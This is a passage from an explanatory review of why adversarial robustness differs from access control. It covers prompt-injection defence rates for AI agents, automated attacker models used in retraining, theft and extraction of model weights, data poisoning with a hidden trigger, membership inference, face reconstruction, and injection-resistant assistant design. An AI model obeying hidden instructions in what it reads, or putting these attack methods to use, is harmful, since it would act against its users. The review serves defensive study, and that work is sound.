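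*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figure of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol's robustness to instructions in outside material, which leaves about one failure in 35. The three companies' rates are not comparable because the companies used different attacks, numbers of attempts and tasks.

### Retraining to raise the attacker's cost

Developers do not claim that one round of training is enough. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a continuing cycle of attack and retraining for the company's browser agent. OpenAI trains a language model to attack the agent and lets it test each attempt in a simulator that returns the agent's reasoning. When this attacker finds a new type of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and releases the updated version.

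OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection, and compares it to scams aimed at people. It tells critics that continued retraining makes attacks steadily harder and more expensive. OpenAI's own attacker also has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's private reasoning.

This is a reasonable aim, since most security measures work by making attacks harder or more expensive. But OpenAI's post gives no success rates or estimates of what an attack costs before and after retraining. Google DeepMind's results are mixed. Before training, a highly successful attack on the smaller Gemini 2.0 model cost under $10. On Gemini 2.5, the number of queries used to build the best TAP attack fell from 2,700 to 2,160 for email and from 4,320 to 2,160 for the calendar. These attacks succeeded less often, especially with email, so the cost per success may still have risen,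 but the query counts don't show that attackers had to work longer.

Retraining also depends on finding new kinds of attack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may repeat the same attack many times, and a model trained on it would learn little about others.

The software developer Willison (2026) thinks the laboratories' training has made injections much harder. But he advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because even after 6,000 failed attempts, a more sophisticated one could succeed. This is a reason to limit what an injected instruction can affect as well as to retrain the model.

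### Do the explanations from image models carry over?

The impossibility result of Tsipras and colleagues is hard to apply to text because it requires a set of perturbations that leave the right answer unchanged, and researchers have not agreed on one for language. The right answer can also depend on information that isn't in the text. A question about poisons may come from a novelist or a poisoner, so a model that sees only the question will sometimes wrongly answer or refuse, even without an attack.

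The right behaviour is usually clearer for prompt injection, because the agent should do what its user asked. But users sometimes ask an agent to follow the instructions in an email, so it can't ignore every instruction from other sources.

Google DeepMind presents Gemini 2.5 as a counterexample to the idea that adversarial training always makes models worse. Its main evidence is a score of 1392 on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, level with other leading models. This shows that a model can train on attacks and remain competitive, but measuring how much performance it lost would require a comparison with the same model trained without the attack data. The robustness gained was also partial, and image models also lose little accuracy when they are trained to be only slightly robust.

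Adversarial training discourages an image model from using non-robust features, but it may teach a language model new ones, as the refusals of blunt commands and fictional settings suggest. This remains a guess, because no experiment on text yet matches the one in which Ilyas and colleagues trained image classifiers on deliberately wrong labels.

A lack of varied training data is a more plausible common cause. It would explain why models learn the style of the harmful requests instead of their content, and the finding Zorz reports suggests that variety matters more than quantity. On CIFAR-10, researchers measured how the accuracy gap narrowed as the training set grew. A similar study of language models would have to measure how often they refuse harmless requests as the number and variety of training attacks increase.

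Researchers have made more theoretical progress on why training against embedding attacks also protects models against written ones. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies this in a simplified transformer with linear layers and uses the analysis to improve the training method. The analysis doesn't explain the training's main drawback, that models refuse harmless requests more often, because the simplified transformer has no such requests to refuse.

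## Why robustness is not protection against unauthorised access

A robust model still answers correctly when someone alters its input, but robustness does not restrict who may read, use or change the system. That requires access control, a set of rules enforced outside the model through passwords, permissions, encryption and isolation from other systems. A system can have either protection without the other. For example, if a hospital trains a model to read X-rays and makes it robust to altered images, someone who logs in with a stolen password can still download the model, copy the patients' scans or swap in a different model without altering any X-rays.

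*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, sets out a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. Its main terms include evasion (altering an input so that the model gets it wrong), data poisoning (tampering with what the model learns from), privacy breaches (extracting information about the training data or the model) and abuse (using the system for a purpose its owner didn't intend). Adversarial training was designed to defend against evasion, not the other attacks, and it can make some privacy breaches easier.

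### Stolen passwords and stolen weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND, identifies 38 methods attackers could use to steal the parameters of the most advanced AI models. A summary of the same title from Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and five levels of security to match. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists nine categories of attack. The first two, running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials, do not require an adversarial example.

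The theft itself can be quick. Bartoldson's WideResNet-82-8 has 79 million parameters, which take up about 316 megabytes at four bytes each. An ordinary 100-megabit-per-second connection can transfer that in about 25 seconds.

As RAND points out, stolen weights let the attacker use the model directly. The attacker no longer needs an account and can ignore any query limit. Robust accuracy doesn't fall as a result, because white-box tests already give the attacker the weights. But the attacker can now search in private for inputs on which the model fails. The attacker can also retrain a stolen language model until it stops refusing harmful requests, which undoes the adversarial training.

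The controls are the same as for any valuable file: keeping few copies, letting few people read them, requiring a hardware key as well as a password, encrypting the stored file, limiting how much data can leave the server, and logging every access. RAND wrote for developers of the most advanced models, and spy agencies have little reason to steal most ten-class image classifiers, but the cheaper measures make sense for both kinds of model.

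### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who can't steal a model's weights may be able to train a copy by querying it, which is called model extraction. The attacker submits many images, records the probabilities the model returns, and trains a new network to reproduce them.

Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, tested whether adversarial training makes this harder or easier. They trained ResNet-34 networks to read house numbers from SVHN, then queried them with unrelated ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They trained the copies with a different design, VGG-16, since a real attacker might not know the original's. The table gives each copy's accuracy on the house-number test set for three numbers of queries:

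| Training of the original | Original's standard accuracy | Copy, 15,000 queries | Copy, 25,000 | Copy, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.14% | 57.17% | 71.65% | 84.29% |
| Single-step attack, ε = 0.10 | 96.41% | 62.91% | 78.12% | 86.36% |
| Single-step attack, ε = 0.15 | 96.37% | 61.48% | 75.52% | 84.07% |
| PGD, ε = 0.10 | 96.47% | 65.39% | 76.26% | 85.72% |

With 15,000 queries, the copy of the PGD-trained model is 8.2 points more accurate than the copy of the standard one. At 50,000 queries the lead is only 1.4 points, and one of the adversarially trained models is slightly harder to copy than the standard model. Khaled and colleagues report that, across their three datasets, copies of adversarially trained models were up to 1.2 times as accurate as copies of standard ones, and in some cases needed less than three-quarters of the queries. The copies also inherited much of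 the originals' robustness, so an attacker gets that robustness without doing any adversarial training.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Khaled's group added ready-made adversarial examples to the training set and retrained, whereas Mądry's method generates new ones at every step. Their robust models lost no standard accuracy, which is unusual and suggests milder adversarial training. The published table also gives identical results for two models (ε = 0.03, single-step and PGD) at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which looks like a copying error. It would be worth repeating the experiment with PGD inside the training loop and several runs per model before relying on the size of the effect.

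The owner can limit queries per account, return only the label instead of all the probabilities, and watch for accounts that send pictures unlike those of normal users. Khaled and colleagues note that monitoring misses some attacks and takes extra computation. A limit per account also does little if one person can open a thousand accounts, so the limit depends on checking users' identities.

### Poisoned training data

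Adversarial training relies on the training labels being correct. Suppose an attacker adds 200 photographs of strangers wearing a green badge to a face recogniser's training set, all labelled "employee". If the model learns to associate the badge with the label, adversarial training may make that association robust.

An intruder who puts on a green badge at the door changes the image by far more than 8/255, so robust accuracy gives no assurance about how the model will respond. Standard accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, because nobody in the test set wears the badge.

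Trainers can recover some of the lost accuracy by adding data, such as half a million unlabelled pictures from the web or the output of a generator that someone else trained, but this gives attackers more opportunities to poison the training set. A trainer can restrict who may add to the dataset, record where each item came from, and store a cryptographic fingerprint of every file to detect later changes. Fingerprints don't help if a picture was already poisoned when the trainer collected it, so someone also has to inspect samples and test the finished model for hidden triggers.

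### Finding out who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training set. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained only on the records of a cancer clinic's patients, membership reveals that someone was a patient there.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured how adversarial training affects this risk. Their attacker looks at the probability that the model gives to the right label, either on the original picture or after a PGD attack on it, and guesses "member" if it exceeds a threshold. Half of the test cases are members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of the better of the two versions:

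| Dataset | Standard training | TRADES | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.85% | 65.59% | 68.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 57.12% | 58.83% | 64.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.43% | 67.08% | 75.67% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacker's lead over random guessing grows from 7.4 to 25.7 percentage points. These are worst-case figures because Song and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on each model. However, a real attacker could estimate a good threshold by training similar models.

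The gap between training and test accuracy under attack explains most of the CIFAR-10 result. The PGD-trained model correctly classified 96.08% of its training images under attack, but only 46.61% of test images. Someone who guesses that an image was in the training set whenever the model withstands an attack on it would therefore be right for 96.08% of training images and 53.39% of test images, or 74.7% on average.

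The leak grows with ε. The best attack was right 66.54% of the time on a model trained at 2/255, 72.43% at 4/255 and 75.67% at 8/255. The leak also varies between classes: a stronger version of the attack identified membership for 90.57% of cat pictures but only 68.88% of car pictures. Cats also lost the most accuracy in experiments by Xu's group, so adversarial training may leak the most about the training pictures of the class whose accuracy it reduces most.

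Song's group tested three further defences that train for provable robustness. On the face images, all six defences made the attack more successful, and one of the provable methods leaked the most (76.05%). On Fashion-MNIST, the attack did worse against the three provable methods than against standard training, at no more than 52.67%. Those models classified fewer than 90% of their own training images correctly, and a model that fits its training data less closely leaks less about it. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that all six defences made the attack more successful, which is not true of the provable methods on Fashion-MNIST.

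### A stronger attack, and a disagreement

Overall accuracy can be a poor measure of the harm. An attacker who is nearly certain about a few people, and right, may do more damage than one who is right slightly more than half the time about everyone. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore repeated the comparison with LiRA, an attack that is much better at identifying members confidently, and counted how many members it found while misclassifying only 0.1% of non-members.

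In LiRA, the attacker trains comparison models, some with the picture in question and some without it. The attacker converts each model's probability p for the right label to log(p/(1 − p)), then fits one bell curve to the results from models trained with the picture and another to the rest. Suppose the curves have means of 6 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, and the target model gives the right label a probability of 0.99. This converts to 4.6, which is about 11 times as likely under the curve for models trained with the picture as under the other.

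Li and colleagues trained 128 models for each method, using about half of 60,000 images for each model, and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is a form of adversarial training that also nudges the model's parameters in a harmful direction during training, so that the finished model depends less on their exact values.

| Training | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 members found | CIFAR-100 robust accuracy | CIFAR-100 members found |
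|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 8.20% | 0.0% | 34.17% |
| PGD | 38.8% | 23.78% | 16.9% | 68.63% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 17.88% | 19.7% | 60.23% |
| AWP | 45.9% | 10.58% | 23.9% | 39.92% |
| TRADES with AWP | 48.8% | 12.43% | 23.3% | 57.51% |

The re-test confirms Song's main result. The attack identifies about 2,460 of 30,000 CIFAR-10 training images after standard training, with 30 false positives, and about 7,130 after PGD training.

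But Song's group also concluded that more robust models leak more, and Li's group's results only partly agree. Li's group found that leakage tends to rise with ε, at least up to 8/255, but that robustness and leakage do not always rise together between methods at the same ε. AWP is more robust than plain PGD training on both datasets and leaks far less. On CIFAR-10, the difference in leakage between AWP and standard training is within run-to-run variation. AWP is also less accurate on its own training images (93.2%, compared with 99.2% for PGD), so closer fitting to the training data probably causes much of the leak. If so, the measures that limit robust overfitting should also help privacy.

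Membership inference is most dangerous when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that someone was in the training set. Suppose instead that an attacker has only a list of a million people, of whom 1,000 were in the training set. At the rates for PGD training, the attack would correctly flag about 238 members and wrongly flag about 999 non-members, so fewer than one in five of the people flagged would be members. With standard training, it would be about one in 13.

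### What protects the training data

The best-known protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the model by capping each example's gradient and adding random noise during training. It combines badly with adversarial training, which relies on each example influencing the model over a whole region of altered inputs. In *DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024), combining the two on CIFAR-10 reduced standard accuracy from 81.34% to 38.64% and robust accuracy from 35.96% to 23.94%. That experiment used only a little noise, and a strong privacy guarantee would require more.

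DeMem adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the variance of the losses in each batch. The penalty discourages large differences in loss between the few unusual images the model is most likely to memorise and the rest. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, the share of members found fell from 20.29% to 12.39%, while standard accuracy fell by 1.2 points and robust accuracy by 0.9. On CIFAR-100, the share fell only from 67.23% to 64.65%. The accuracy loss is small enough to make DeMem worth trying, but it offers no guarantee, and a hospital shouldn't rely on it to protect patient data when releasing a model trained on that data.

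### Rebuilding faces from the weights

In a model inversion attack, the attacker has the weights of a face recogniser and a program that generates realistic faces. The attacker adjusts the generated face until the recogniser identifies it as a particular person with high confidence. A separate classifier then checks whether the result resembles that person.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, argue that robust features let attackers reconstruct recognisable faces from a model's training data. People can usually see these features, whereas non-robust features reveal nothing to an attacker. To test this, they reversed adversarial training. They altered a picture of one person until the model identified it as someone else, then trained the model to give that second identity. The share of reconstructions that were recognisable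 fell from 84% for the five networks trained without this step to 6.5% for the five trained with it, but the latter were more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

If Torp's group is right, adversarial training should expose faces more. Their measurements could not settle this, because every model in their comparison of existing privacy defences had 0% robust accuracy at 8/255, and differences appeared only with alterations of 0.0025 (about 0.6/255) or less. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026), from the same laboratory, then tested adversarially trained models and found that they leaked far less under the usual attack than expected from their robustness.

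Much of that apparent privacy resulted from how it was tested. Using a different loss and a step size ten times as large raised the share of recognisable faces for 25 of 26 combinations of model and dataset. For one adversarially trained network, the standard judge recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions, while a judge that was also adversarially trained recognised 90.1% of the same images. With both changes, a formula fitted to other models' robustness predicted leakage better, and its pseudo-R² (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) rose from 0.317 to 0.740.

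The same mistake weakened early tests of robustness, where a failed attack looked like a good defence. The 6.5% may also be too low, since it comes from the unmodified attack. The link between robustness and reconstruction now looks plausible, but all of this evidence comes from one laboratory and from face recognition, and neither judge can replace a person looking at the pictures. A company that holds a face recogniser has reason to guard the weights as carefully as the photographs, because this attack requires them.

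### When the model is the gate

Sometimes access depends directly on a learned model's output, as when a door unlocks based on how the model classifies a camera image. Robustness does matter here, because an attacker who can make small changes to the image would nearly always fool a standard network.

Yet even the best published CIFAR-10 model, with a robust accuracy of about 74%, fails on about one attacked input in four. If the attacker may try n independently drawn inputs, the chance that at least one works is

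$$1-r^{\,n}$$

where r is the robust accuracy. The table shows how quickly this grows:

| Robust accuracy | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 26% | 59% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |

The robust accuracy in the second row is roughly the ceiling that Bartoldson's group predict for CIFAR-10. Even at that level, an attacker with ten attempts would probably get in. To limit the chance of a break-in over those ten attempts to 1%, the gate would need a robust accuracy of 99.9%.

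No door works exactly like this benchmark, and the calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The inputs are independent.** Ten photographs of the same face are nearly the same input. If the first one fails, the others probably will too.
- **The attacker controls the pixel values and can find the alterations that work.** This usually takes a copy of the model, and a camera makes it hard to deliver exact values.
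- **Any wrong answer opens the door.** Robust accuracy counts every kind of mistake, including the 6.3% of unaltered images that the best model gets wrong. A door opens only if the model mistakes a stranger for someone on the list.
- **The alterations stay within 8/255.** An intruder can also wear patterned glasses or hold up a photograph.

The first three make the estimate too high for a real door, while the last can make it far too low. A limit of three attempts helps against someone standing at the camera, but it helps less against someone who has copied the model and tests disguises at home.

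A permission check fails in a different way. Suppose the door reads a card that holds a secret 128-bit key. An attacker who makes a billion random guesses has about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of finding the key. A key that is wrong by one bit works no better than any other wrong key, so the attacker has no gradient to follow towards the right one. The check can still fail if someone steals a card, exploits a software fault or follows an employee through the door. A sensible design requires both the card and the face, because a thief then has to defeat two protections with different weaknesses.

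### Limiting what an assistant can do

An assistant that can read email and send files also controls access, because it decides which of its user's permissions to use. Adversarial training makes it less likely to obey an instruction hidden in a message, but it still obeys some. The designer therefore also has to consider what the assistant could do if it obeyed one.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (2025) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and has no firm boundary between them. The Centre therefore advises developers to expect that injections will sometimes work, and to restrict the system's actions with ordinary software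 that doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

CaMeL, the design presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), does this thoroughly. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a contract to the address in Anna's latest email.

1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find Anna's latest email, extract the address, send the contract there.
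2. A second model reads the email and extracts the address. It can't use any tools, so an instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program.
3. The software that runs the program keeps a record of where each piece of information came from and who may see it.
4. Before sending anything, it checks this record against fixed rules. If an injection has fooled the second model into returning a stranger's address, the rules can block the message or ask the user first.

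On AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for testing assistants under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. (The first version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL.) This resembles the accuracy gap in image models, but CaMeL also provides a guarantee about which actions the assistant can take, whatever wording the attacker uses. That guarantee is only as good as the rules, which someone has to write. The guarantee also doesn't stop a hidden instruction from making a summary misleading, and users who see too many requests for approval may start to click "yes" without reading them.

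Simpler limits on what a system can access or do can prevent much of the harm in many cases. An assistant that summarises incoming mail doesn't need permission to send any, and one that compares prices doesn't need access to the user's saved card.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of protection for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and make the systems resilient to unauthorised people who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the measures must address data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and doesn't prescribe adversarial training. A provider who trained a robust model but left its training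 data open to tampering would have addressed only part of the duty.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Providers must test these models adversarially and must separately ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act's introductory text mentions protecting model weights and controlling physical access, so this second duty is close to RAND's subject.

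The two articles apply from different dates. Providers of general-purpose models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then got two more years, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were also due in August 2026, but the EU moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 through amendments that took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

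Article 15 may not apply to the face recogniser at the door, although its owner still has good reason to test it. The Act lists remote biometric identification as high-risk but excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, including for entry to a building.

### Threats and controls

| Threat | Effect of adversarial training | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Small alterations to an input | Fewer succeed | Adversarial training, tested with AutoAttack and adaptive attacks |
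| Larger or different alterations | Uncertain, sometimes none | Tests of those alterations, a second check that doesn't use the model |
| Stolen password | None | Hardware keys, few permissions, access logs |
| Theft of the weights | None | Few copies, encryption, limits on outgoing data |
| Copying through queries | May make copying easier | Verified accounts, query limits, labels without probabilities |
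| Poisoned training data | No reliable protection | Restricted write access, records of origin, file fingerprints, inspection |
| Membership inference | Usually makes it easier | Less overfitting, differential privacy where the accuracy loss is bearable, restricted queries |
| Rebuilding faces from the weights | Probably makes it easier | Secrecy of the weights |
| Repeated attempts at a learned gate | Raises the number needed | Attempt limits, a card or key as well |
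| Instructions hidden in an assistant's reading | Fewer succeed | Minimal permissions, fixed rules on actions, user approval for serious ones |
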